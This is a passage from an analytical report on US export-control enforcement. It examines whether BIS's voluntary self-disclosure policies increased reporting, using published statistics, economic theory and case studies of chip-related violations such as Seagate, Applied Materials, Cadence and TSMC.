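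Grunewald mentions *qui tam* lawsuits as an alternative, in which an individual sues the violator and keeps part of the penalty. Such suits accounted for about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered in 2022 under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. They might reduce BIS's workload, since private lawyers would do more of the work. But a plaintiff would have just as much trouble collecting from a reseller with no money. A federal judge in Florida also ruled in 2024 that these suits were unconstitutional, and that decision was under appeal in mid-2025.

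### How paid insiders would change the decision to disclose

Awards could influence firms that can pay penalties even if nobody claims an award. They give everyone who knows about a violation a reason to report it, which raises the chance of detection toward the level at which disclosure breaks even, about 50%, or 25% if failing to disclose makes the case egregious.

Suppose OEE has a 5% chance of discovering a violation without an insider, and that each employee who knows about it decides independently whether to report. If *n* employees know and each has a probability *r* of reporting, the chance of detection is

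*p* = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Employees who know | *p* if *r* is 1% | *p* if *r* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 14% |
| 8 | 12% | 37% |
| 20 | 22% | 66% |

If eight people know, raising *r* from 1% to 5% moves the firm past the 25% threshold. If 20 know, it moves the firm past both thresholds. The figures for *r* are invented, and employees do not really decide independently. They may be loyal to the same manager, or one may report because a colleague is about to. But the calculation shows why awards should have more effect on a large company, where many people handle a sale, than on a smuggling operation run by two partners.

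An internal investigation also increases *n*, because lawyers, auditors and the people they interview all learn about the violation. A firm that has already found a problem would therefore find it harder to keep secret as the investigation went on. This could make some firms more reluctant to investigate, adding to the disincentive that Factor D may already create.

Timing would also matter more, because the firm could lose its VSD credit once BIS opened an inquiry in response to an employee's report. The bill would require BIS to open one within 60 days if the report was credible. Compliance staff would normally have to wait out their 120 days, but the sales manager's assistant, who saw the same emails, could write to BIS on the first day.

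## Whether reporting rose, and whether it spared the agency work

BIS judged its new disclosure policies a success within a year. In January 2024 Axelrod said that firms were reporting more serious violations, that tips about other firms had increased, and that agents were closing minor cases faster. BIS backed these claims with percentages, mostly in speeches, but gave a starting number for only one of the percentages.

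### The published counts

BIS made these comparisons public between April 2023 and December 2024:

| Date | What BIS counted | Periods compared | Change | Starting number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | All VSDs | Before and after June 2022 | No material change | Not given |
| January 2024 | All VSDs | Fiscal 2022 and 2023 | Roughly constant | Nearly 500 |
| January 2024 | Potentially serious VSDs | Fiscal 2022 and 2023 | Up nearly 80% | Not given |
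| January 2024 | Tips from industry | April–December 2022 and 2023 | Up 33% | Not given |
| March 2024 | Leads from industry tips | Year before and after April 2023 | Up about 20% | Not given |
| September 2024 | Significant VSDs | 12 months before and after the policies | Up nearly 30% | Not given |
| September 2024 | Tips that gave actionable leads | 12 months before and after the policies | Up nearly 20% | Not given |
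| December 2024 | Significant VSDs | 18 months before and after the policy | Up nearly 70% | Not given |

The January figures come from the speech that BIS (2024) published. The March figure comes from Axelrod's *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* (2024), and the December figure from his *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (2024). The September figures come from *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*, in the trade newsletter WTTL.

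Because the total stayed near 500, an 80% rise in serious disclosures implies a fall in minor ones. For example, if 50 were serious in fiscal 2022, then 90 were serious in 2023, and minor disclosures fell from about 450 to 410. The smaller number of minor disclosures may still have covered as many violations, because from April 2023 firms could combine several in one report.

There is no comparable figure for 2025 or 2026. The main text of BIS's annual report for fiscal 2025 gives the number of warning letters, seizures and end-use checks, but not of disclosures or tips. *Export Enforcement*, BIS's review of 2022, did not count disclosures or tips either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether firms have disclosed more or less since the change of administration.

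### A rise that began before the policy

BIS credited its policy changes with the increase in disclosures (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell repeated the 80% figure in arguing that the changes favoured disclosure (Levin, Houle and Onwuchekwa-Banogu, *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies*). But the figure compares fiscal years, which run from October to September, and the memorandum that made deliberate silence an aggravating factor came out on 18 April 2023, after more than half of fiscal 2023 had passed.

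The other percentages suggest that serious disclosures were rising before then. Suppose BIS had received a steady ten a month until the memorandum:

- Fiscal 2022 would have had 120, and an 80% rise would bring fiscal 2023 to 216.
- About 65 of the 216 would have arrived before mid-April 2023, leaving 151 for the next five and a half months, or about 27 a month.
- The September figure, a 30% rise over 12 months, allows only 156 for the whole year after the memorandum.
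- That would leave five for the final six and a half months of that year.

A steady climb in disclosures fits BIS's three percentages much better than a rush followed by a stop, which almost certainly did not happen. For instance, invented half-yearly counts of 40, 60, 90, 90, 105 and 128 from October 2021 to September 2024 would produce all three percentages, ignoring the odd weeks in April. In that series, serious disclosures more than double before the memorandum and grow more slowly after it. Other series would fit too, but not one in which the count was level until April 2023 and then jumped.

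This assumes that BIS counted the same thing each time, which it may not have done. Axelrod spoke of "potentially serious" violations in January, and BIS of "significant" ones in September. In January he also described them as the disclosures BIS had marked highest priority, so the count depends on how officials sorted them. BIS only began sorting disclosures into two tracks on 30 June 2022, nine months into fiscal 2022, so officials must have classified most of that year's disclosures afterwards or used an older label. If they became readier to mark a doubtful case as serious, the count would have risen even if firms sent in the same reports.

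Firms also had more rules that they could violate. The United States imposed sweeping export controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the chip controls followed in October, the first month of fiscal 2023. An article in Law360 suggested that BIS set up the two tracks because of an "influx" of disclosures related to Russia, Belarus and China. Since the total number of disclosures hardly changed, these may have replaced more routine disclosures.

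An earlier increase had nothing to do with the new incentives. VSDs rose by 50% between fiscal 2013 and 2014, according to *Keynote Speech of David W. Mills* (Mills, 2015), a talk by a former head of export enforcement. The government was then moving less sensitive military and satellite equipment from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's, and exporters had to learn which rules now applied. Only 64 of the disclosures concerned the transferred military items, so the move may not explain the whole increase. But the increase came without a new reward or threat, because BIS did not revise its penalty guidelines until 2016.

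The National Law Review reported a Justice Department official as saying that self-disclosures there had also doubled since 2021. The department had changed its own policies in that time, which may explain some of the rise, but companies may also have become more cautious in general. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024), Pearce, an adviser at the consultancy Torres Trade Advisory, attributed the 80% figure to companies' lower tolerance for risk. He added that he did not know many large organisations that "roll the dice" by staying silent. If he is right, few large firms needed the threat of a higher penalty to make them disclose.

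Serious disclosures probably increased, and the April 2023 memorandum may well have contributed. BIS could show how much by publishing monthly counts under a fixed definition, with separate totals for Russia and for chips.

### How disclosures ended

Older records suggest that few disclosures lead to a fine. Of the VSDs that BIS both received and resolved in fiscal 2005, it closed 55% after finding no violation and 42% with a warning letter, according to an archived BIS page. In fiscal 2006, the shares were 52% and 48%, according to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Cases*, so none of those disclosures ended in a fine.

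These percentages leave out slow cases. An investigation that leads to a fine can easily take more than a year, so BIS would not receive and resolve the disclosure in the same fiscal year. This may explain a discrepancy that Export Law Blog found in figures for 2004 to 2006. One table, which may have included only the quick cases, had 8, 2 and 0 cases ending in administrative sanctions in the three years, while another had 12, 18 and 28 disclosures that BIS had resolved administratively.

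The law firm Winston & Strawn later reported BIS's estimate that, historically, less than 3% of disclosures had resulted in a civil penalty. At nearly 500 disclosures a year, that would be fewer than 15 fines. Pearce said in 2024 that the vast majority of disclosures still ended in warning letters. The 455 warning letters of fiscal 2025 do not show how many disclosures ended that way, because OEE also sends them after investigations it started itself.

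*Bureau of Industry and Security Compliance Note* (2024), published in August, reviewed ten years of disclosures by universities. At least nine involved possibly illegal exports to parties on the Entity List, including some shipments of genetic material, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). That is about one a year across all US universities. BIS used the disclosures to show universities where they tended to go wrong, a benefit that a count of fines would not measure.

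### More tips, but fewer leads from each

Tips from industry rose by 33%, but the leads they produced rose by about 20%. The two figures cover different periods, one of eight months and the other of about a year, so the comparison is rough. Taken at face value, they mean that the average tip became about 10% less likely to produce a lead. For example, if BIS had received 100 tips and obtained 20 leads before April 2023, it would have received 133 tips and obtained 24 leads afterwards. The extra 33 tips would have produced about one lead for every eight tips, compared with one for every five before.

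BIS also tracked what it did with suspicious activity reports, which banks file with FinCEN. By January 2024 its analysts had reviewed over 500 that mentioned possible export evasion and had acted on nearly 20% of them, by sending a lead to agents, advancing a case or preparing an Entity List proposal. By December, Axelrod said, they had reviewed over 1,400 and acted on more than 160, or roughly 11%. Of the 900 or so reviewed in between, they had acted on perhaps 60, about 7%. Some of the rest may have led to action later. But as with the tips, the later reports seem to have been less useful than the earlier ones.

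The additional reports may still be useful. BIS's percentages count every lead equally, but a single tip about a large chip shipment could justify reading hundreds of others.

### Penalty totals and the few cases behind them

BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. It attributes the increase to the new administration's stronger enforcement. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal penalties, which include forfeitures and restitution, rose from $6 million to $216 million.

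One settlement accounts for most of the civil increase. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to pay $95 million. Civil penalties in other periods depended just as heavily on a single case:

| Period | Civil penalties | Largest case | All other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At least $300 million | Seagate, $300 million | Not given |
| 2024 | $10 million | A Pennsylvania company, nearly $6 million | About $4 million |
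| 2025 | $108 million | Cadence, $95 million | About $13 million |
| October 2025 to mid-April 2026 | Over $258 million | Applied Materials, $252 million | About $6 million |

The total for the last period is from Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary. Excluding the largest case in each year, civil penalties roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, but from a very low base. Starting from 2024 also matters, because civil penalties in 2025 were well below the Seagate fine alone. Cadence also pleaded guilty to criminal charges, so its case probably added a good deal to the criminal total.

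Indictments rose about 45%, from 112 to 162. This count is better evidence that enforcement increased because one large settlement cannot distort it, but it includes every type of case that BIS's agents work on.

Neither measure is a good indicator of self-disclosure. Fines often follow years of investigation, so a 2025 settlement may stem from a report, or an agent's discovery, made long before. Disclosure also halves the base penalty, so if a firm that would otherwise have paid $100 million reports itself and pays $50 million, the policy has worked but the annual total is $50 million lower. If firms break the rules less often because they fear being caught, penalties should eventually fall.

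### What economic theory predicts

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) makes the standard economic case for rewarding confession. It proposes a penalty for those who confess equal to what they could expect to pay if they stayed silent (*p* × *U* in the earlier model), or very slightly less.

A firm with a 5% chance of being caught and a $200 million penalty if it is caught has an expected penalty of $10 million if it stays silent. If the agency charges slightly less than that for a confession, the firm will confess. The offer doesn't make the violation more attractive in advance, because a firm planning one expects to pay about $10 million either way. It saves the agency the work of finding the violators who confess. It also lets firms exchange a small risk of a ruinous penalty for a smaller, certain one, which most would prefer.

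By this logic, BIS's standard discount of half is right only if *p*, the chance of being caught, is 50%. If *p* is 5%, the discount has to be 95%, which OEE can give but does not promise. Under the same model, OEE should not forgive everyone who comes forward. If the firm in the example could sell $100 million of chips illegally, confess and get a warning letter, its expected penalty would drop from $10 million to almost nothing.

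The saving in agency work in the model depends on two assumptions that fit BIS poorly. The first is that a confession needs little further work, but OEE still has to check the firm's account. The second is that the violator knows what it did, but a firm may not know if its distributor deceived it.

Firms disclose violations because they might otherwise be caught. If an agency cuts investigators because disclosures save it time, the chance of detection, *p*, falls and the same discount brings in fewer reports. More firms come forward if the agency instead uses that time to look for violators who stayed silent, because this raises *p*.

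### Lessons from pollution and price-fixing

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a similar scheme since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a firm that finds, promptly discloses and corrects a violation can avoid all or most of the punitive part of the fine, though the EPA can still recover what the firm gained by breaking the rules.

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that firms disclosed under this policy with those in the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. They found that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more often concerned reporting or record-keeping than pollution. They therefore doubted that the policy was prompting much serious self-auditing, although the EPA cited the number of disclosures as a sign of success.

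This finding probably applies to export controls. A firm risks far more by admitting to an illegal sale than to a late form, whichever agency it reports to. BIS evidently expected the same pattern, since it built a fast track for minor disclosures and then aimed the 2023 policy at significant ones. But the EPA study cannot show whether the 2023 policy worked, because the Audit Policy had no equivalent of Factor D, which counts deliberate silence against a firm.

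Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) compared facilities that had disclosed violations under the Audit Policy with facilities that had not. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Short and Toffel's later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that regulators subsequently shifted inspections away from the firms that had disclosed, and that those firms' compliance improved. That is fairly good evidence that self-reporting can save an agency work without letting offenders off too lightly.

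Export enforcement could reproduce the first result more easily than the second. An agent who contacts a company may well prompt it to check its records and disclose what it finds. BIS has done something similar for Russia. Axelrod described letters to more than 20 American companies whose products kept turning up in missiles and drones in Ukraine, each with a list of over 600 foreign parties that had continued to sell dual-use goods to Russia. A server maker that received such a list for China would have a strong reason to check it for its own distributors.

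The reduction in inspections is harder for BIS to copy. Environmental regulators visit the same factories repeatedly, so they can skip a visit to a firm they trust. BIS mostly checks buyers abroad, and even if it trusts a US manufacturer, it still has to check where a distributor's customer has put its servers.

Evidence from antitrust is more encouraging, but the situation is less similar. In 1993 the Justice Department began to guarantee leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation began, and to extend it to employees who cooperated. Nathan Miller studied two decades of federal cartel cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Simply counting discovered cartels would have had the same flaw as BIS's count, since a rise could mean better detection or more cartels. Miller therefore reasoned that if leniency helps the authorities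 find cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should jump when it begins and then fall below their old level, as fewer cartels remain to be found.

The cases followed that pattern. Miller's estimates imply that the policy raised the detection rate by roughly 60% and reduced the formation of new cartels by about the same proportion.

Cartel members race to confess because every one of them knows about the crime and only the first gets full leniency. Smuggling can work similarly when a sales manager and a distributor arrange a diversion together, because each has to worry that the other will talk. But a manufacturer deceived by its distributor has no accomplice who might confess first. Cartel leniency can also protect the individuals responsible, which an export disclosure does not do.

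BIS could use Miller's test if it published the counts. If the policy works, serious disclosures should jump, and violations detected from all sources should later decline. The test would work best for rules that had stayed the same for several years, which excludes the rules on advanced chips for now.

### How much work the fast track saved

Axelrod said that agents could resolve smaller matters more quickly, citing an average BIS response time of "well under" 60 days for minor disclosures. That figure measures how long a firm waits for a letter, not how long officials work on the file, which could be four hours or 40 in the same period.

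The figures in this example are invented. Suppose BIS receives 450 minor disclosures a year, and the fast track cuts the time for each from 20 hours to five. That saves 6,750 hours a year, the work of three to four full-time employees. Suppose also that serious disclosures rise from 50 to 90 a year and that each takes 200 hours. The extra 40 take 8,000 hours, 1,250 more than the fast track saved. The office is no less busy, but it spends more of its time on serious violations.

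Those 8,000 hours may be more or less time than agents would have spent without the disclosures. If agents would have found the violations anyway, the firm's documents shorten the investigation. Otherwise, each disclosure gives them a useful lead but also adds an investigation.

The agency seems to have moved towards more important cases. In December 2024 Axelrod said that the share of its cases involving a priority technology, user or use had risen from 70% to more than 85% in a year. Disclosures may have contributed, but since October 2023 BIS managers' performance plans have also included how closely their office's work matches those priorities. That gives managers a reason to choose such cases, and to describe borderline ones as priorities.

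### Who follows up, and who explains the rules

Axelrod had about 150 agents and 40 analysts at the end of 2024. The United States made more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021, or over 210,000 per agent. There were only three or four disclosures per agent each year, but Pearce said that most agents who receive one "just want to get rid of it". An agent who feels that way about a disclosure of paperwork errors may also read a serious one too quickly.

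More staff would help. The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $151.9 million to hire 290 special agents and to raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq. The request also covers 57 analysts and 38 engineers who could testify in criminal trials. The engineers could be especially useful in chip cases, which may depend on whether a product exceeds a technical threshold. But Congress would have to approve the money, and new agents would need training before they could handle complicated disclosures.

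Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has defended the expense by telling Congress that agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines each year. If managers judged agents on that basis, handling disclosures would look unproductive, since most end with no fine and the rest with a reduced one. A tip that stops a shipment from a small reseller may also produce no fine.

The government is expanding enforcement while doing less to explain the rules. CSIS found in September 2026 that government-led training and outreach had slowed, which in its view made companies' own compliance programmes more important than ever. Under Axelrod, BIS had contacted nearly 6,000 companies in three years, a record, to tell them about new rules and warn them about illicit buyers. It had also assigned an agent to each of 40 research institutions, so universities knew whom to call about a doubtful shipment.

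Exporters still want help. BIS's licensing staff answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before. The increase could reflect better service, more confusion about the rules, or both. Some training also continues. In spring 2026 the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, ran a webinar series called *Export Compliance Essentials*, which included a session on outreach visits, enforcement and voluntary disclosures, for $25.

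Large chipmakers can manage without such sessions because they employ specialists. A cut in outreach matters more for small distributors and freight companies, which handle the goods nearer to the point where smugglers divert them. Their staff may see an odd delivery address or a last-minute change of buyer, but they have no reason to report it to OEE if nobody has told them it might indicate a violation.

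## How violations involving advanced chips have come to light

Settlement orders, prosecutors' statements and press reports sometimes show how agents first learned of a particular violation, which BIS's percentages do not. The table covers the main public cases since 2023. The first five are settlements concerning hard drives, design tools, factory equipment and supplies, and the rest concern AI chips or the servers that contain them.

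| Case | What went where | Who surfaced it first | How long that took | VSD | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei | Seagate, by announcing that it would keep selling | About a month | None mentioned | $300 million fine |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45 million of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | Cadence's own lawyers, five months before a subpoena | Five years | None to prosecutors; none to BIS mentioned | $95.3 million fine from BIS and a guilty plea |
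| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million of chipmaking equipment to SMIC | Not public | Not public | None mentioned | $252.5 million fine |
| Exyte, 2026 | $2.85 million of factory instruments to SMIC | Exyte | Not public | Yes | $1.5 million fine |
| Coastal, 2026 | $400,000 of cleaning brushes to SMIC | Apparently BIS, which sent an inquiry | Not public | None mentioned | $1.7 million fine, suspended |
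| TSMC | AI chip dies that reached Huawei | TechInsights, by most accounts | Not public | Told the US in October 2024; unclear if a formal VSD | Possible fine of over $1 billion, according to Reuters |
| Megaspeed | Suspected diversion of chips | Commerce Department monitoring | Not public | None mentioned | Criminal investigation |
| Super Micro servers, 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers to China (alleged) | Not public | Not public | None mentioned | Three people charged |
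| Texas and Florida prosecutions | AI chips (alleged) | Not public | Not public | None mentioned | Indictments and arrests |

These cases involve three kinds of company. Some are established firms that misread or stretched a rule and may disclose the violation once they see the mistake. Others discover that a customer has diverted their products. The rest are smugglers and shell companies, which will not report themselves.

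### Which cases become public

Exyte is the only one of the five settling companies that clearly filed a VSD. This does not show that most chip violations reach BIS by other routes, because BIS publishes its settlements but rarely publishes the letters that close most disclosures. In fiscal 2025 BIS issued more than eight warning letters for every administrative enforcement action it completed.

Public cases can understate the share of violations that come to light through disclosure. Suppose BIS learns of 100 chip-related violations, 80 from disclosures and 20 from its own work. It fines four of the firms that disclosed and ten of the others, and closes the remaining cases with a letter. The public sees only the 14 cases that ended in fines, so the share that began with a disclosure appears to be 29% (four of 14) instead of 80%.

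The distortion is probably smaller for the most serious violations, because BIS is likely to fine a firm for a large sale to Huawei or SMIC even if the firm disclosed it. Firms may have disclosed many smaller errors involving chips without anyone outside BIS hearing of them.

The settlements with Seagate, Cadence, Applied Materials and Exyte all concern sales that ended before April 2023, when BIS began to count a firm's deliberate nondisclosure against it. These cases are therefore better evidence of how violations surface than of whether the policy has changed firms' decisions about disclosure.

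### Seagate: a violation in plain sight

In August 2020 BIS tightened its controls on Huawei through the foreign direct product rule, the same rule that Bosch misread. Seagate's two hard drive competitors stopped supplying Huawei. According to a 2021 investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee Minority Staff, Seagate's chief financial officer said on a public conference call that September that the company saw no restriction on its own shipments and no need for a licence.

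The staff collected other public signs. One investment firm wrote that Seagate's continued sales were "common knowledge" in the storage industry. Deutsche Bank's analysts attributed a five-point rise in Seagate's market share to those sales. In March 2021 a newspaper reported that the Commerce Department was investigating.

Seagate kept shipping drives to Huawei until late September 2021. BIS (2023) found that Seagate had by then sent 7.4 million drives and extended more than $1 billion in credit to help Huawei pay for them.

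Seagate and BIS disagreed about the law. Paul, Weiss' *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations* explains that Seagate thought the rule required it to consider only the last stage of its manufacturing. BIS considered the whole process, which included laser inspection equipment that was subject to the EAR. In January 2021, a supplier of such equipment warned Seagate that drives made with it could fall under the rule if they were going to Huawei, but Seagate then increased its sales.

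BIS could read in the financial press most of what a VSD or a competitor's tip would have told it. The agency needed to decide what its rule meant and act on it. The Senate staff complained that BIS had encouraged firms to keep shipping by failing to clarify the rule's scope and enforce it. BIS told them that such investigations could take as long as five years, but it announced the fine about two and a half years after the conference call.

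The staff suspected that Seagate had calculated that its profits would exceed any penalty. If so, it was wrong, because the $300 million fine was more than twice BIS's estimate of its net profit on the sales. But the fine was only about 14% of the statutory maximum of roughly $2.2 billion, and Seagate could pay it in 20 quarterly instalments of $15 million.

Even so, the amount suggests that BIS took a severe view of the case. Under the old cap of $250,000 per violation, the base penalty for Seagate's 429 violations would have been about $107 million in a non-egregious case. BIS must have either considered the conduct egregious or set the penalty well above that base.

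BIS announced the fine on 19 April 2023, the day after Axelrod's memorandum on deliberate nondisclosure. In the announcement, the director of OEE urged companies that discovered violations to disclose them.

### Applied Materials: a lawful route that was not lawful

Applied Materials knew it needed licences to sell to SMIC. BIS informed the company by letter on 25 September 2020 and added SMIC to the Entity List in December. Between 2020 and 2022 the company applied for more than 100 licences for shipments to SMIC and its subsidiaries.

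It also found what it believed was a way to ship without one. Until then, it had built its ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, largely in Massachusetts. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, it set up a separate process for SMIC's orders:

- Workers in Massachusetts began building the main modules.
- The company sent these to South Korea with nearly all the remaining parts.
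- Workers there completed and tested most of the modules.
- The Korean subsidiary shipped the equipment to SMIC.

The company's trade compliance group concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. Customs law uses that test, but the EAR do not. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a shipment passed their checklist for transformation.

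This could be seen as a misreading of the rules or a stretch of them, depending on how much weight one gives to Applied Materials' motive. Managers had begun discussing the Korean process in spring 2020, in case the government restricted sales to customers such as SMIC. The day after BIS's letter, one manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. The company feared losing business worth more than $1 billion a year to foreign competitors. But BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules, and Applied Materials (2026) attributed the violations to its "misunderstanding" when it announced the settlement.

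BIS has not explained how it discovered Applied Materials' shipments. The company had disclosed grand jury subpoenas before the settlement, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), though no criminal charges followed.

Two facts strongly suggest that Applied Materials did not file a VSD. Exyte's settlement agreement begins by recording that Exyte disclosed, but Applied Materials' agreement has no such passage. Applied Materials' fine of $252,500,300 was also the statutory maximum, exactly double the equipment's value of $126,250,150. With a timely VSD, the base penalty could not have exceeded half the statutory maximum.

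Disclosure might therefore have saved the company about $126 million, but a compliance team that thinks its shipments are lawful sees no violation to disclose. Asking BIS about the Korean process before using it would have been better protection. The company was already applying to BIS for permission to ship the same kind of equipment from Massachusetts. But it had a commercial reason not to ask about the Korean process, because BIS might have refused.

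Edwards (2026) reports in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible had left the company by the time of the settlement. A firm may find it easier to admit a mistaken interpretation once the people who adopted it have left.

### Exyte and Coastal: what disclosure saved

Kharon, a research company, points out that almost all of BIS's chip-related settlements in early 2026 involved SMIC. This may be because agents started with a single important buyer and worked outward to its suppliers. If so, a supplier that doesn't disclose a violation risks being caught through its buyer, even if nobody at the supplier talks.

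Exyte's Chinese subsidiary, which was helping to build a plant for SMIC in Beijing, arranged for local distributors to deliver 884 items there, mostly flowmeters and pressure transmitters. The items were EAR99, meaning they were subject to the EAR but not on its list of controlled products. They still needed a licence because of the buyer. Exyte knew who the buyer was, but did not realise that US rules could apply when one Chinese company delivered goods to another, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*. When it learned of the problem, it investigated and filed a VSD.

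Coastal PVA Technology, a small California company, makes brushes for cleaning silicon wafers. Between May 2021 and May 2024 it sold $400,088 worth of brushes and related products to two SMIC companies, mainly through distributors. It had no formal export compliance procedures. After BIS inquired, a senior executive replied that the company had not known about the restriction.

BIS fined Exyte $1.5 million and Coastal $1.7 million, although Coastal's goods were worth only a seventh as much as Exyte's. Coastal's fine could be this high because the maximum for small sales is a fixed amount of about $374,000 per violation. If Coastal had disclosed its violations and BIS had considered the case non-egregious, the base penalty would have been at most about $200,000.

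Coastal may never pay its fine, however. BIS suspended it for a year because the company showed that it had limited means, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026). Coastal must train its staff and audit its compliance programme during that year. It has so far paid nothing, although it apparently did not disclose its violations, while the firm that did disclose has paid $1.5 million. The threat of a higher fine for not disclosing does little to deter a company that could not pay even the lower fine.

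Lawyers disagree about how much Exyte gained from its VSD. Edwards considers the credit meaningful, since the statutory maximum was over $5 million. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) agrees that disclosure lowered the fine, but stresses that BIS still charged Exyte even though it had cooperated and unaffiliated distributors had made the deliveries.

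The comparison with the $5.7 million maximum overstates the benefit, because that maximum applies only to egregious cases. If BIS considered Exyte's case non-egregious, the base penalty would have been at most $2.85 million without a VSD and about $1.43 million with one. The actual fine was slightly above the lower figure, so on that reading Exyte received the standard halving and nothing more for its cooperation. Bosch's result was similar. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) puts the fine at half the value of the company's sales to Huawei.

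Applied Materials paid twice the value of its sales, about four times the rate that Exyte and Bosch paid and the widest gap the penalty matrix allows. The cases differed in more than disclosure. Ion implanters matter far more to a chip plant than flowmeters do, and Applied Materials had built a production process around its mistake. Fisher-Owens, an export controls specialist whom Kharon interviewed, thought the company's size mattered too, because BIS believes that big companies ignore small penalties. He also took the fine as a sign that BIS will seek the full amount where there is "no real mitigation".

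### Cadence: five months to decide

In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because of supercomputers that it believed had a role in nuclear weapons work. The same day, the export control officer at Cadence, which makes tools for designing chips, warned colleagues that sales to the university would need licences. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying a customer called Central South CAD Center, which was the university under another name. The subsidiary made 56 sales and loans worth $45.3 million before stopping in September 2020, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*.

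Some employees in China knew who the customer was. In May 2015 the head of sales there told colleagues to be careful about which name they used, because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians installed equipment on the university's grounds, and one called the site a "military based campus".

Staff elsewhere had less information, but enough to raise questions. The customer's address in Cadence's database did not exist, though it closely resembled a real one at the university. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about the company in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence exported another $15.6 million of products to the company after that. In 2019 Cadence had asked the customer for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but such a letter offers little assurance because a front company has a strong incentive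 to sign it.

Cadence's American lawyers noticed the warning signs in September 2020, when a change in BIS's rules led them to check customers more closely. They halted sales to the customer. Cadence then agreed to transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that one employee called "the same customer", and moved software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021. BIS charged these transfers as a further violation because Cadence had reason to know the original exports were illegal.

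The Commerce Department subpoenaed Cadence that February, and the Justice Department did so in November 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025). Cadence had about five months between finding the problem and receiving the first subpoena. It may have had less time to earn credit if agents had already opened an inquiry.

*Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, lists Cadence's failure to disclose its violations to prosecutors among the reasons for the terms of the plea. Cadence got only partial credit for cooperating, partly because it did not volunteer relevant messages or offer interviews with some employees in China. The criminal fine was 20% below the maximum.

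Fenwick's *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* concludes that both agencies punished Cadence severely for failing to self-disclose. The evidence is clear for the Justice Department but indirect for BIS, whose order does not mention self-disclosure. BIS fined Cadence $95.3 million, a little more than twice the value of the 56 sales and loans, so the fine must have included almost no discount. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so Cadence paid just over $140 million in total.

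A timely disclosure could have saved Cadence tens of millions of dollars even under the rules of 2020. Factor D would have made little difference, because a case in which staff hid a military customer would probably have counted as egregious anyway.

### TSMC: learning about a customer from a stranger

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Four years later, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. According to a Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia, after hearing of the finding, TSMC notified the US government about two weeks before the press reported the discovery.

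Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* gives a somewhat different account, in which TSMC promptly alerted the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's processor. Both accounts could be true if the order and the teardown came close together. The difference matters because it affects whether TSMC's own checks get some credit for finding the violation or an outsider gets it all.

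Either way, the discovery came late. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reports that the customer had been with TSMC since before the 2020 restrictions, according to Taiwan's economics ministry, and that TSMC made no shipments to it after 11 October 2024. Grunewald writes that by then TSMC had reportedly made enough dies for Huawei to produce more than a million Ascend 910Cs, a newer processor.

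The customer was reportedly Sophgo, a company affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining firm Bitmain. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to prove it. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the restrictions took effect.

Under the Huawei rule, whether TSMC broke the law depends on whether it knew, or had reason to know, that Huawei was involved. BIS counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, and can infer that awareness from a firm's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. If TSMC could recognise a suspicious design in October 2024, it might have to explain why it had not recognised earlier ones. Grunewald thinks TSMC probably violated the rules.

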